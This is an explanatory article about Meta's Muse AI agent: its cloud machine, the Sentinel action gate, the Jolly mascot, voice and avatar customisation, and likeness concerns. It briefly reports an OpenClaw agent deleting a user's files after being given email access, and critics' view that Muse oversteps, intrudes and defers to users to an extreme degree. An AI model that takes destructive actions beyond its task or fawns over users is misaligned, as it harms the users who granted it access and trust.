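# Avatars, voices and Instagram sharing in Meta's Muse: Jolly and the November 2026 release

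## What Muse is and what Meta released in November 2026

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Besides answering questions, an AI agent can use tools and accounts to carry out tasks, such as booking a restaurant table, if given the right access. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. On 5 November, it began offering US users live voice calls with the agent, in which an animated avatar listens and speaks. Users can keep the default avatar, a furry cartoon character named Jolly, or make their own, and choose from hundreds of voices. They can also make a video of the avatar dancing for Instagram Stories, where photos and short videos normally disappear after 24 hours.

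The avatar represents software that may have access to its user's email, calendar and bank account, so the design of its face and voice matters more than it would for the same cartoon in a game.

### The agent and its computer

People tell Muse what they want done by messaging it in the Muse app or in WhatsApp. Meta's launch statement, *Introducing Muse*, lists tasks such as sending an email, booking travel, filling out web forms, lowering a bill and selling a car for a better price. For a longer goal, Muse drafts a plan and adjusts it as the user's life changes. In one of Meta's examples, Muse can turn a recipe video that the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list, suggest a menu for a dinner party and check the guests' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations. Muse can also make documents, web pages and small interactive tools such as spending trackers and study guides,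 according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026).

Each person's Muse runs in Meta's cloud on its own virtual machine, which Meta calls Muse Secure VM. A virtual machine is a computer that exists as software, and one physical server can host many of them, each with its own storage and programs. NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, describes Muse's machine as a cloud-based version of a personal computer. It contains a file system, a terminal (a text window for typing commands) and a web browser, which the user can watch as Muse works, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. It also stores the user's data and login credentials. Since none of this depends on the phone, Muse can keep working after the user closes the app, and it sends a message when something changes or a step needs approval.

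How much Muse can do depends on what the user connects to it. The technology news site SiliconANGLE lists email, calendar, financial, health and fitness, and smart home apps, and NDTV also lists shopping and payments. Muse also draws on the user's Facebook and Instagram profiles for context, according to Social Media Today, a trade publication. The user chooses each service and sets Muse's level of access to it, so Muse might be able to read email but not send it. The user can also limit permission to a single task, a single transaction or a fixed period.

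A second program, the Sentinel, runs on the same machine as Muse but separately from it. Everything Muse tries to send to the internet or a connected service must pass through the Sentinel, which allows the action, blocks it or refers it to the user. To make a purchase, for example, Muse finds the item in its browser and asks the user to approve it. If the user agrees, Muse can pay through Link, a service of the payments company Stripe, which generates a single-use card number so that the shop does not see the real card details. Meta executives told Axios that people who face a prompt for every small action start to approve requests by reflex. Muse therefore requires approval for more sensitive steps and goes ahead with low-risk ones that the user has authorised before.

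Muse resembles OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers. Axios recalled that an OpenClaw agent deleted files from the Mac of Summer Yue, who works at Meta, after she gave it access to her email. A virtual machine in the cloud keeps an agent away from the files on a user's laptop, but it doesn't protect an inbox that the user has connected. The safeguards for the inbox are the permissions and the Sentinel.

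Some obstacles are outside Meta's control. *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer, lists making reservations among the things Muse does for free, but the restaurant booking service Resy has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

Most people pay nothing for Muse. Meta sells two subscriptions for heavier use, Power at $20 a month and Maximum at $100. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the "vast majority" of users and that the subscriptions help cover the cost of computing. Muse has no ads, though Wang said Meta was exploring ways to earn money from commerce.

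### Whose face the avatar is

Meta has used the word "avatar" in another sense for years. Its older Meta Avatars are cartoon figures that people make of themselves on Facebook, Instagram and the company's virtual reality headsets. Users match the figure's hair, skin and clothes to their own, and it represents them to other people in stickers, profile pictures and virtual rooms.

A Muse avatar represents the agent, even though the user chooses its appearance. On a call, the user talks to the avatar, which speaks Muse's words. "Your avatar" on Meta's apps can therefore mean an avatar of the user or one of the user's agent. A dancing Muse avatar in a friend's Instagram Story represents the friend's agent.

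From launch, users could name their agent, create an avatar for it and customise how it communicates, including how readily it makes unprompted suggestions. The November release added live calls, in which the avatar's face responds while the user is still talking.

### From the September launch to the November release

Meta announced Muse on 8 September for iPhone, Android, the web and WhatsApp, in the US only. In its launch statement, Meta promised support for its AI glasses "soon".

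Meta first showed live conversation two weeks later at Connect, its annual conference for developers. The keynote was on Wednesday 23 September in US time, but some reports date the preview to 24 September because of time zones. Meta's *Save the Date* had scheduled the conference for 23 and 24 September in Menlo Park, California, with an evening keynote. AsiaOne's *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent* (2026), published in Singapore on the 24th, dates the keynote to the 23rd. Axios published its coverage, *Mark Zuckerberg predicts Muse will become a "personal superintelligence" for billions* (Fried, 2026), at 5:15 p.m. California time that Wednesday, when it was already Thursday in London. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called Muse the centrepiece of the company's vision and said users would soon be able to talk to it.

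After a six-week wait, Meta's *Give Your Muse a Voice* (2026) went online at 10:30 a.m. California time on Thursday 5 November. Wang posted on X the same day that "muse voice is out for everyone in the US!" The words "for everyone" fit reports of a gradual rollout in late October, so some users probably had the feature before the announcement.

To start a call, the user taps a phone icon in the top-right corner of the Muse app. The avatar can fill the screen, sit beside the chat or be hidden for a voice-only call. The user can interrupt Muse mid-reply. Meta suggested using calls to brainstorm, plan a trip or rehearse a job interview, and said that Muse would work on tasks in the background during the conversation. A user who is out walking or making dinner can therefore give Muse a task without typing.

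Calls work in the Muse app on mobile, on the web and on the Mac. That list does not include WhatsApp, where users have been able to text Muse since September. The release was limited to the US. Blake (2026), in *Meta’s Muse Gets Real-Time Voice and Expressive Avatars, Not in Canada Yet*, reported that Muse was still absent from Canada's App Store on 5 November and that Meta had given no date for launching it there. Canadians who wanted to speak to a Meta product had to use Meta AI, the company's more conventional assistant, whose standalone app has offered voice chat in Canada since April 2025.

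Meta's announcement, which WebWire's *Give Your Muse a Voice* reproduces in full, ended by saying that voice conversations were "coming soon" to AI glasses and Muse Charm. It was the second time in two months that Meta had said "soon" about the glasses. Muse Charm is a small portable device for talking to Muse that Meta unveiled at Connect. *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* describes it as a strapless smartwatch that shows the animated agent on its screen. In September Meta planned to ship it before the end of the year and had not released a price, though Bloomberg reported that it would cost about as much as a smartwatch. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that any of this has changed or that voice has reached more devices or countries, although the press could have missed a quiet extension.

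### The names

Meta uses the name Muse for the agent, the language models behind it and many other products, several of which have "voice" in their names. The informal name "Muse Voice" comes from posts like Wang's and covers the whole November release, including both voice and video calls. Meta's own terms are Muse Realtime Voice for the technology behind the spoken conversation and Muse Realtime Avatar for the technology behind the moving picture.

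Muse Voice Transcribe, the name most likely to mislead, is a speech-to-text model that Meta released on 1 September, a week before the agent itself. TechRepublic noted that it recognises several languages in real time and labels who is speaking. Meta offers it to software developers for streaming transcription. It does not generate speech or have an avatar. An article about "Muse Voice" from the first days of September is probably about this model, since nobody outside Meta's tests could call the agent yet.

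| Name | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| Muse | The personal AI agent, and the app in which people use it |
| Muse Spark, Muse Wonder | Language models; Spark powered the agent at launch |
| Muse Secure VM | The virtual machine on which each user's agent runs |
| Muse Realtime Voice | Meta's technology for live spoken conversation with Muse |
| Muse Realtime Avatar | Meta's technology for generating the avatar's moving image during a call |
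| "Muse Voice" | Informal name for the voice and video calls of November 2026 |
| Muse Voice Transcribe | A separate speech-to-text model |
| Muse Charm | A portable device for talking to Muse, not yet on sale in November |

The Wonder models arrived in October. *Meta's Muse AI agent gets a voice chat mode* (Gangwar, 2026) lists them among the upgrades Muse received in its first two months.

### How many people use Muse

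The most widely reported figure is 10 million downloads in the 40 days after launch, a period that ended on 18 October. The figure is an estimate by Sensor Tower, an outside market research firm, and covers only the US. TechCrunch reported it, and other outlets repeated it from there, including EconoTimes in *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). Only 11 other apps had reached 10 million US downloads that fast.

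Meta's own number is close. Zuckerberg told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people "in the U.S. and Canada" had set up Muse accounts, according to Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, a report for the Associated Press. The two counts measure different things, since someone who uses Muse only in a browser or in WhatsApp has an account but has downloaded nothing. Their agreement still makes a gross error in either one less likely. The mention of Canada is hard to square with Blake's report that the app was missing from the Canadian store two weeks later. Meta groups the US and Canada as one region in its financial reports, and Zuckerberg may simply have used the customary label. On where people could get Muse, the store listing is the better evidence. (Veiga also puts the launch in August, which is a slip.)

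Early growth was slower than these totals suggest. The Information, a technology news site, reported that a little over 500,000 people used Muse in its first week. The next day, Zuckerberg said on stage that "millions" had tried it. Threads, Meta's text-based social network, had reached 100 million users in five days, but it had the advantage of opening in about a hundred countries at once and letting people sign up with their existing Instagram accounts.

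Advertising explains some of the later growth, though nobody has measured how much. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse accounted for 23% of Meta's advertising spending in September and 39% in the first weeks of October. Over the same period, Muse rose from 73rd to 21st among US brands by how often people saw their advertisements. The firm also estimated that 30% of new US users were still opening the app a week later. If that rate held for everyone who downloaded Muse, about three million people were still using it after their first week. The rest of Meta's apps together averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the same quarter.

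All of these figures date from before 5 November. At that time, users could give their agent a name and a face, but only early testers, if there were any, could call it. The figures therefore don't indicate how many users have taken up calls.

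## Jolly, the default character

Jolly, Muse's default avatar, is a fuzzy creature with a rounded body and rosy cheeks. Meta also uses Jolly as Muse's mascot, so people who have replaced it in their own app or never installed Muse still come across it online.

### What it looks like and where it came from

Journalists mostly described Jolly by comparing it with toys and film creatures. In *People Are Already Lusting After Meta's New AI Assistant Muse*, published on the technology site Futurism, Landymore (2026) placed it somewhere between a Labubu, a furry collectible doll with a toothy grin, and a bean-shaped contestant from the video game *Fall Guys*. In *Don't Believe His Lies*, a Gizmodo column, Dellinger (2026) joked that Jolly differed from a Labubu just enough to avoid a copyright lawsuit, and later likened it to a yeti. The A.V. Club's *We're aware of Meta's push to sex-meme its AI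 mascot* (2026) compared it to an Ewok, one of the furry forest creatures from *Star Wars*, crossed with a baked bean.

Meta added Jolly after it launched Muse. It mentioned neither Jolly nor avatars in its launch statement of 8 September, although users could make an avatar from the start. Sataua (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse* that Meta introduced Muse first and "later gave it Jolly", but did not give a date. Jolly was in circulation by 23 September, when Alexandr Wang posted a picture of the character on X.

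Nobody seems to have taken public credit for drawing Jolly. Fortune asked Meta about the character's design and got no answer. The launch statement refers readers to a companion piece from Meta, *How We Designed Muse*, but that piece came out with the agent, before Jolly arrived.

*Meta debuts Tamagotchi-style "charm" housing an AI agent* (Hahn, 2026), an article in the design magazine Dezeen, credits the Muse Charm device to the design team that Meta recently set up under Alan Dye, who used to lead design at Apple. That credit is for the hardware, and it would be a guess to say that the team also designed Jolly, the character on the screen.

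Jolly had its first big audience at Connect, where Muse was the main topic of the keynote on 23 September. A Bloomberg photographer photographed the mascot at the event, on 24 September according to Fortune's caption. At the end of the keynote, Mark Zuckerberg presented Muse Charm, which Dellinger described as a pendant that would house a personalised version of Jolly, much as a Tamagotchi, the 1990s keyring toy, houses a digital pet. The pendant went on sale on 3 December, according to Meta's *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026), so Jolly is now available on a device other than a phone or computer.

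### The September memes

Wang was responsible for much of Jolly's fame. Around the time of Connect, he posted many AI-generated images of the character on X. Some were sexual, showing Jolly in suggestive poses and, in a parody of a film scene, in bed with two men. Landymore thought one of the suggestive pictures was meant to promote Muse's integration with Box, a cloud storage service.

Other people on X joined in with their own sexual images, and at least one made a video. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and Spotify also each posted a tame version of the meme to announce that Muse could connect to their services.

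The A.V. Club attributed the sexual posts to Meta employees but named only Wang. Its article draws on Landymore's, so the two aren't independent investigations, though both link to the posts.

It is less clear how much of this Meta planned. Landymore read Wang's captions, which teased users for finding the character attractive, as a deliberate invitation to make more of the same. The A.V. Club called the posts part of an "apparent effort" to promote Muse. Dellinger saw the mascot's spread as Wang's personal project and could find no reason for the sexual posts. All three were inferring a motive from the posts. A senior executive publicly promoting his employer's new product is marketing by any ordinary standard, but we can't conclude from that whether anyone else at Meta approved the jokes.

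The campaign was also an odd match for Jolly's look, which Dellinger called kid-friendly. On 30 September the children's advocacy group Fairplay issued a statement about OpenAI and Meta using "kids' mascots" for AI agents, and Sataua cited it as a sign that not everyone was charmed. By then people had been making sexual jokes about the character for a week, and several of the jokes came from the head of Meta's AI work.

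Landymore wrote both that it was too early to say whether the memes were bringing in users and that the strategy was working. The second remark seems to mean that other people had started making the memes, which is a much weaker result than getting people to sign up for an agent. Dellinger noted that Muse had been near the top of the App Store since its launch weeks earlier, so the app was already popular before most people could have heard of Jolly. Later growth coincided with the Connect keynote and a large advertising campaign as well as the memes, so nobody outside Meta can say how much of it, if any, was due to the mascot.

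Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and is a prominent critic of the AI industry, told Fortune that such mascots are "entirely marketing", meant to generate articles about Meta giving AI a cute face. Sataua conceded that the article quoting Zitron was one of them. Justin Joseph, who teaches public relations at Boston University, said a company can also use a character in social media posts, merchandise and product guides, and that people find it easier to talk about a named character than about "an AI agent". He compared this to the Roomba, which few owners would call an autonomous robotic vacuum.

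### What critics made of the design

Opinions of Jolly are easy to confuse with opinions of Muse, partly because people use the same name for both. Wang's own captions and Landymore's headline both used "muse" for the character. A complaint that "Muse" is annoying could be about the character or about the program sending too many messages.

Opinions of the mascot and the app do not always match. *My point of view about the Meta Connect 2026 keynote* (Skarredghost, 2026), a post by a virtual reality blogger who attended, called the mascot "super super super cute" and described conversation with Muse in the demonstration as very natural. But the blogger did not expect to use the agent because they disliked the idea of an assistant reading all their data. Dellinger's column acknowledges that technology commentators had given the app rave reviews, but treats the mascot as a menace.

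Dellinger accused Meta of trying to "chibi-wash" its image. The term is modelled on "whitewash" and refers to chibi, a Japanese style of drawing characters as small and childlike. Dellinger's argument was roughly that most of the public has no strong reason to want an agent that mostly buys things, because they don't have much spare money, but a cute digital pet could appeal to anybody. People would sign up to play with it, get used to carrying a device that listens for their voice, and forget about the permissions they had granted. Meta would then have access to their data even if they never used the agent for anything.

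Much of this criticism rests on Meta's record, and Dellinger lists privacy fines and harm to young users among the reasons for distrust. The prediction about Jolly is weaker, since Dellinger gives no evidence in the column that the character had changed anyone's behaviour. Whether a cute mascot makes people trust an agent more is a question for experiments, which a later section discusses. Meta also promises in its launch statement that Muse does not share conversations, or the data on a user's virtual machine, with the company's advertising systems, and that users can disconnect a service whenever they want. These promises address part of the criticism, but they don't help the people Dellinger was most worried about, who have forgotten that there is anything to disconnect.

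A different objection came from the design press. Fear (2026) stated it in the title of *Meta’s new AI avatar is making me feel infantilised*, which Creative Bloq published two days after the keynote. An alternative headline for the article called the avatar a distraction from the bigger picture. The complaint is about tone. An adult may not want to hand over an inbox to something that looks like a nursery toy. Unlike Dellinger's argument, this objection doesn't depend on the company's record.

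*Extended musings on Meta Muse* (Bell, 2026), written for the design magazine Wallpaper* in late November after a couple of weeks with Muse, described the assistant as cuddly, with a chatty manner that hides how much is going on underneath. Bell noted that plenty of companies had already given conversational software a character, but thought the stakes were higher here because the company was Meta.

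Most of Bell's specific criticisms concern the agent's behavior. The article describes a general consensus that Muse can overstep, push its way into conversations, defer to the user to an extreme degree and create busywork around tasks that did not previously exist. Swapping Jolly for another avatar would fix none of this. The deference is a borderline case, though, because users could easily see a fawning manner and a cuddly body as parts of one personality.

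The most general defence of mascots is *POV*, an October opinion piece for the design site It's Nice That by Kevin Walker, chief creative officer of the design studio Buck. It links the new AI mascots to the human habit of seeing faces in everything, and its title says that AI needs mascots and that only humans can make them. Walker has a professional interest in that conclusion, and his studio has worked for Meta. According to Buck's *Meta Connect 2024* (2024), it designed the conference's visual identity three years in a row. These facts don't make the argument wrong or suggest that Buck drew Jolly. But Walker sells mascots and is endorsing them in general, so his piece counts for less as praise of Jolly than the blogger's three "supers".

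### Jolly beside Clippy and OpenAI's Dots

Landymore presented Jolly on 24 September as something new among the large AI companies. The nearest precedent in the article was Mico, a character for the Copilot assistant that Microsoft had promoted much less heavily. But OpenAI unveiled its Dots just five days later, on 29 September, and Walker's piece groups Muse and Dots with a third mascot, Anthropic's Claw'd.

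Dots are colourful characters with accessories such as berets, bow ties and glasses. OpenAI told Fortune that its design team developed them with outside partners and drew partly on an earlier feature called Codex Pets. The team tried abstract shapes, recognisable objects and various materials before settling on interchangeable shapes, colours and accessories. It wanted something approachable that would not get in the way of work.

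OpenAI also gave its characters practical uses. Several agents may share a workspace, so distinct names and looks help people tell them apart, and animations show when an agent is working. A Muse user has only one agent, so Jolly does not need to be distinguishable from others. Having a single character that everyone recognises is better suited to memes. Spotify could post its own Jolly and expect people to get the reference, but a system of interchangeable parts has no single character to borrow.

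Clippy, which Fortune's headline used as a comparison, was the animated paperclip that offered help in Microsoft Office from the late 1990s. Many users found it more annoying than helpful. Like Jolly, it was a default character that users could replace with another.

| | Jolly | Dots | Clippy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look | One furry creature with rosy cheeks | Many colourful characters with accessories | A paperclip with eyes |
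| Can the user replace it? | Yes, including with an avatar of their own | Yes, and choosing a character is optional | Yes, from a small set of alternatives |
| When it appears | On calls, unless the user hides it, and on Muse Charm | With the agent, including animations while it works | When the user asked for help, or when Office guessed that they needed it |

The last row matters most for the comparison with Clippy, which got much of its reputation from interrupting people who had started typing a letter to ask whether they wanted help. Jolly avoids that problem on a call because the user has chosen to start the conversation, but Muse also makes suggestions that nobody asked for. Bell's complaint about an assistant that shoehorns itself into the conversation is very close to the old complaint about Clippy. Both are about behaviour, which a better-looking character would not change.

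### What being the default means

A user who never opens the avatar settings will have Jolly, a furry creature, as the face of their agent. The next section explains how to replace it.

A large share of Muse users may have kept Jolly, since people often leave default settings alone, but this is a guess. Neither Fortune nor the other outlets that covered the mascot reported a figure, and the public counts of downloads and accounts don't cover avatars. Some of the earliest users may also have made an avatar before Jolly was an option.

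Even a precise count of Jolly users would be hard to interpret as a measure of popularity, because it would include both people who love Jolly and people who have never thought about it. With Dots, the choice is a little more informative, since OpenAI lets people start without selecting a character. For Jolly, a better measure would be how many users switch away and later come back. The pictures of Jolly on X can't replace that measure, because anyone with an image generator can make one without opening Muse.

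## Choosing an avatar's look and voice

Users customise Muse through several largely unrelated choices. They can replace Jolly, the default character, with another look, and choose a name, a voice and a communication style. During a call, they can also ask Muse to play a role, such as a job interviewer.

| Choice | What it affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Look | The character on the screen | A purple cat |
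| Name | What the user calls the agent | Euler |
| Voice | How spoken replies sound | A New Yorker, a pirate |
| Manner | How the agent communicates, and how often it makes suggestions unprompted | Fewer suggestions |
| Role | The part it plays in one conversation | A boss, a hiring manager |

Users have been able to change an avatar's look, name and manner since September, and to choose its voice since calls were introduced. They can also ask it to take on a role, which doesn't need a setting.

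Look and voice seem to be independent. In the November announcement reproduced by WebWire, Meta says users can change the voice whenever they want and does not mention changing the avatar at the same time, so any voice can presumably be paired with any avatar. Manner is also separate from look. Someone who likes Jolly but finds Muse pushy can keep the avatar and turn down Muse's proactiveness, which TechRepublic lists alongside the name and the avatar.

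It is less clear whether a voice style also changes an avatar's wording. A pirate, for example, is recognisable by vocabulary as much as by accent. *Meta给AI装上“脸”和“嗓子”* ("Meta gives AI a 'face' and a 'voice'"), a 2026 article by the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains that Muse's speech model generates what to say and how to say it together. A voice style could therefore affect both, though Meta's announcement doesn't address this.

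### Making the character

People made their own characters well before they could call them. A reporter for the technology site The Verge turned their Muse into a purple cat for an early review, according to *Meta’s Muse AI works and creeps me out*, the aggregator AInauten's summary of the article.

IT之家 lists people, animals and other characters as replacements for Jolly. The article's Chinese word for "people", 人物, also covers fictional human characters, so the report doesn't show that Meta lets users copy a real person.

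*能和Muse打视频电话了！* ("You can now video-call Muse!", 2026), from 智东西, another Chinese technology outlet, gives more examples. Alexandr Wang's avatar is a white dog in a green jacket, and Mark Zuckerberg's is a man in a white robe and laurel wreath. Two X users posted calls with a blue-haired anime character and a red-haired cartoon woman. In one of Meta's videos, Muse wears a cowboy hat.

With Meta's older avatars, people pick the features from menus. A menu that covered purple cats, Roman robes and a particular anime character would have to be enormous, so users of the new avatars more likely describe what they want or supply a picture, and software generates the character from that. Meta has had its own image generator, Muse Image, since July, and it would be an obvious tool for the job, but Meta's November announcement doesn't name the software that draws the avatars.

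Muse may also offer ready-made characters. Axios wrote at launch that users can "create" an avatar, while TechRepublic wrote of "choosing" one. This difference in wording is weak evidence, though, and both outlets could be describing the same screen.

Whatever the user starts from, a single still design is enough. Meta's software generates the character's expressions, lip movements and gestures during the call, as the next section explains.

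Meta's announcement includes directions on where to tap to start a call, but none for changing the avatar. Its promise that people can change their choice whenever they want refers specifically to the voice. But users can replace Jolly with another avatar, and changing it again is probably no harder.

### Hundreds of voices

Users choose the voice in the Muse app. Meta advertises "hundreds of voices", including ones with "the energy of a New Yorker or the flair of a pirate". It suggests picking a style to suit one's mood, which implies that people will change voices often.

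In *Meta makes Muse agents speak*, an article for Social Media Today, Hutchinson (2026) calls these custom voices and describes them as a New York accent and pirate speech. Meta, however, presents the New Yorker and the pirate as two of hundreds of options, so they are more likely to be ready-made styles than voices that a user designs. The word "energy" also suggests more than an accent, perhaps a faster pace or a blunter delivery.

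Muse generates the speech for every reply, because it composes new sentences for each conversation and whole replies can't be recorded in advance. According to 智东西's account of a technical post that Meta published around Connect, Muse Realtime Voice produces voice tokens, small units of encoded speech, which the system turns into sound. An entry in the voice menu is best understood as a preset, a saved style that the model follows when it generates speech.

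The preset voices may be based on recordings of people, since developers generally train speech models on such recordings and a preset can imitate one particular speaker. Meta did not say in its announcement whether any of the hundreds of voices belongs to an identifiable actor. That would matter a good deal to the actor, though it makes no practical difference to someone choosing a voice.

At Connect, Zuckerberg said that users could describe the voice they wanted and adjust its speed and accent, and Meta showed Muse characters with different voice styles. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), who covered the keynote for the Associated Press, reported that people would be able to customise the agent "to look and sound unique". The voices thus include both presets and generated styles, at least in the version that Zuckerberg presented.

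The 5 November announcement covers only the menu. Meta may have included voice descriptions in the release and left them out of a short post, or it may have held them back. Reports from that day don't settle this. Gangwar, for instance, mentions only picking from several hundred styles.

The difference matters more as the menu grows. Listening to five seconds of each of 300 voices would take 25 minutes. Someone who already knows they want a slow, low voice with a Scottish accent would much rather describe it. Most people will probably try a handful and stop, in which case the order of the list will strongly influence which voices become common.

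According to Meta's instructions for its glasses, users of its older assistant, Meta AI, can choose a language, pick a voice from a list and set the speaking rate with a slider on the "Language and voice" page. The page has no separate accent control, so users can get a different accent only if another voice on the list has it. Adjusting the accent separately, as Zuckerberg described, would let them keep a voice they like and change only its accent.

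One X user praised the range of voices in a reply to Zuckerberg's announcement of the feature, according to 智东西. Hutchinson wondered why Meta was convinced that people wanted the feature at all, given that similar options had failed. Hutchinson's example was the set of celebrity-styled chatbots that Meta introduced in 2023. The celebrities included Tom Brady, Paris Hilton and the YouTube personality MrBeast, Fortune (2023) reported. The bots replied in text while an animated face rolled its eyes or laughed, and Zuckerberg said that audio would follow within a year.

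The comparison is partly fair. Both times, Meta bet that a personality would make people want to talk to software, and the celebrity characters of 2023 weren't enough. But Muse users pick their own characters instead of getting ones Meta picked. The celebrity was also the main reason to open one of the 2023 chats. Muse's voices are an option in an app people already use for email and shopping, so they don't have to attract users by themselves. If most users try the pirate once and go back to a plain voice, Meta will have lost very little.

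### Wang's dog plays the boss

The best-known custom Muse is Wang's dog, Euler. On 5 November, Wang posted a video on X of a call with it. He wrote that he had asked Muse for advice about "a sticky situation" and described Muse as "sage and calm as always".

According to 智东西, Wang asked Euler to play his boss so he could rehearse a meeting. In the role-play, the boss had summoned him for posting too many memes on X. The joke had some basis in fact, since Wang had posted memes of Jolly in September.

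Wang said in his defence that he was using humour to promote Muse. Muse, as the boss, kept pressing him on whether he had done it during working hours and whether people might think the company was endorsing some of the content. It finally advised him to keep Muse fun but make clear that the posts were personal expression, add a disclaimer and not spend working time on them.

Muse's questions were better than its advice that Wang post the memes in his own time and label them as personal. Wang had just said that the memes promoted Muse, which is plausibly part of his job as the executive in charge of Meta's AI, so the advice didn't fit his defence. A disclaimer would also do little to persuade the public that a senior executive's jokes about the company's own mascot had nothing to do with the company. Muse came close to this problem when it asked about endorsement, but a demanding boss might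 also have asked who had approved the posts.

The call still gave Wang the rehearsal he asked for. He had to defend himself out loud and then answer a follow-up question he had not written, which is hard to practise alone.

The call also shows that an avatar's look is separate from its role. Wang had his usual character, a small white dog in a jacket, play a manager, though nothing about its look suggests one. His phrase "sage and calm as always" fits this, since it describes the character's settled personality rather than the boss who had been questioning him about his memes.

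Meta's own interview demonstration works the same way. The Muse in the cowboy hat plays a hiring manager and asks about the user's background. The user mentions ten years in sales, an MBA and a coffee start-up, and Muse suggests opening with the start-up because it shows a willingness to take responsibility. The user has also asked Muse to email the recruiter after the practice session to confirm the date. The same character is therefore a pretend interviewer and a real assistant in one call, and the user has to keep track of which one is speaking. Confusing the two would do no harm here. It could be more awkward if someone rehearsed a resignation with an agent that can send email, although Muse's permissions and approval prompts are meant to catch such mistakes.

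Both videos are promotional, and Wang and Meta chose which calls to show, so we can't tell from them how often Muse drops a role halfway through or gives worse advice than this. They also don't show that the avatar improved the rehearsal, since a user on a voice-only call could have asked Muse to play the same boss and faced the same questions.

### Agrippa, Rem and Donna

Zuckerberg's Muse is Agrippa, the man in the robe and laurel wreath. Zuckerberg spoke with it live on stage at Connect and said that talking to Muse was efficient as well as fun and cute. The name presumably refers to Marcus Agrippa, the general who won many of the emperor Augustus's battles for him. A loyal and very capable deputy is an apt namesake for an agent that is supposed to carry out its user's plans.

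The Rem avatar came from a user who posted a screen recording on X after the November release, showing a call with the blue-haired anime character. The avatar appeared as a small round portrait whose mouth moved during the conversation. Its name and hair match a popular character from *Re:Zero*, a Japanese series of novels and animated programmes, and 智东西 treats the avatar as an existing character that the user liked.

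Another user posted a call with Donna, the red-haired cartoon woman. They asked Donna to explain Muse's voice feature, then cut in to ask which button turned it on. Donna told them there was no need to apologise and continued the instructions. The user said the exchange still felt natural. Donna might be a nod to Donna Paulsen, the red-haired legal secretary in the American television drama *Suits*, but a shared first name and hair colour are weak evidence.

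These characters differ in how much they draw on other people's work or identities. Euler the dog seems to be Wang's own invention. Agrippa refers to a real man, but he died in 12 BC. Rem, if the identification is right, belongs to a publisher and an author who are still selling the series. If Donna comes from *Suits*, the avatar is based on both a fictional character and the appearance of the living actor who played her.

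### Copies of real people and copyrighted characters

Meta's announcement of the voices and avatars includes no rules about copying people or characters. Facebook's and Instagram's terms have long forbidden users to post material that infringes other people's rights, and those terms would cover an avatar video shared on Instagram. A call that only the user sees is different because nothing has been posted, and the character's owner would normally never find out.

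The Rem call shows that one user got an avatar that viewers could recognise as Rem, and that Muse animated it during a call. If Meta has a filter for well-known characters, it did not stop this one. It may still stop many others, since users rarely post recordings of requests that Muse refused. It is also unclear from the recording whether the user typed a description or supplied a picture. This matters for enforcement, because blocking the word "Rem" would not stop an uploaded image. The call is not evidence that Meta allows copyrighted characters, either through a licence from the publisher or by deciding to tolerate such avatars.

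The Rem example provides even less evidence about voices. 智东西 describes the character's look and moving mouth, but does not report that it sounded like the actor who plays Rem in the series. A user could have paired the face with any of the hundreds of preset voices.

In the United States, the law can protect a person's voice as part of their identity. In 1988 a federal appeals court ruled that the singer Bette Midler could sue over a car advertisement in which another singer had imitated her. A generic New Yorker voice doesn't imitate any particular person, but if users can describe any voice they like, some will ask for a film star's, and Meta would have to decide whether Muse should refuse. With a fixed menu, the company can check every voice before release, which may be one reason to launch with presets.

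The same problem arises with faces, and Meta has already had trouble with it in another product, Muse Image. When Meta released Muse Image in July 2026, it let people apply AI effects to photos others had posted on public Instagram accounts (Fortune, 2026). Account holders who objected had to opt out. Meta later withdrew the feature, according to CMOtech US, a marketing technology news site, which saw the withdrawal as a sign of how sensitive consent and attribution have become.

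Meta's withdrawal of that feature suggests that the company is willing to launch first and retreat if people object. The withdrawal doesn't set a rule for Muse's avatars, because the feature edited photos and was unrelated to them. An avatar that copied an ex-partner or a colleague would raise a similar objection, and the copy would also talk. The person copied might not learn of it unless the user showed the avatar to others, for instance by sharing it as a dancing video. An opt-out would be of little use to someone who doesn't know the copy exists.

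## How a live call with the avatar works

After choosing a look and a voice, the user starts a call by tapping the phone icon once. If the user asks, "What should I cook tonight?", the avatar's mouth starts moving and the voice starts answering a little under a second after the question ends.

Muse Realtime Voice handles the call's audio, and Muse Realtime Avatar handles the video. Zuckerberg said at Connect that Meta had trained a new real-time model to animate Muse as it talks, according to 智东西.

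### From a question to a spoken reply

Many voice assistants run three programs in sequence. One turns the user's speech into text, a language model writes an answer, and another reads the answer aloud. An avatar adds a fourth, which analyses the audio and moves the face to match. Each program adds delay, and information is lost between them. A transcript doesn't record that the user sounded worried, and a written answer doesn't specify which word to stress or where to laugh.

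Muse's voice and face share a stream of voice tokens, according to 智东西's report on Meta's technical post. A voice token is typically a number, or a small group of numbers, that represents a brief slice of speech. In Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, each step covers 80 milliseconds, so a three-second sentence takes about 38 steps. Meta's slices may be longer or shorter.

Muse Realtime Avatar generates the avatar's lip movements, expressions and gestures from the same tokens that become sound. If the tokens encode a laugh, the avatar can open its mouth as the laugh begins, because the system doesn't have to wait for the audio and then identify the sound.

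Timing matters because people are good at spotting bad lip-sync. According to a recommendation for broadcasters from the International Telecommunication Union, viewers start to notice when the sound runs about 45 milliseconds ahead of the picture or about 125 milliseconds behind it. At 25 frames a second, 45 milliseconds is just over one frame. Sharing tokens removes one source of mismatch, though the sound and picture may still reach the phone at different times.

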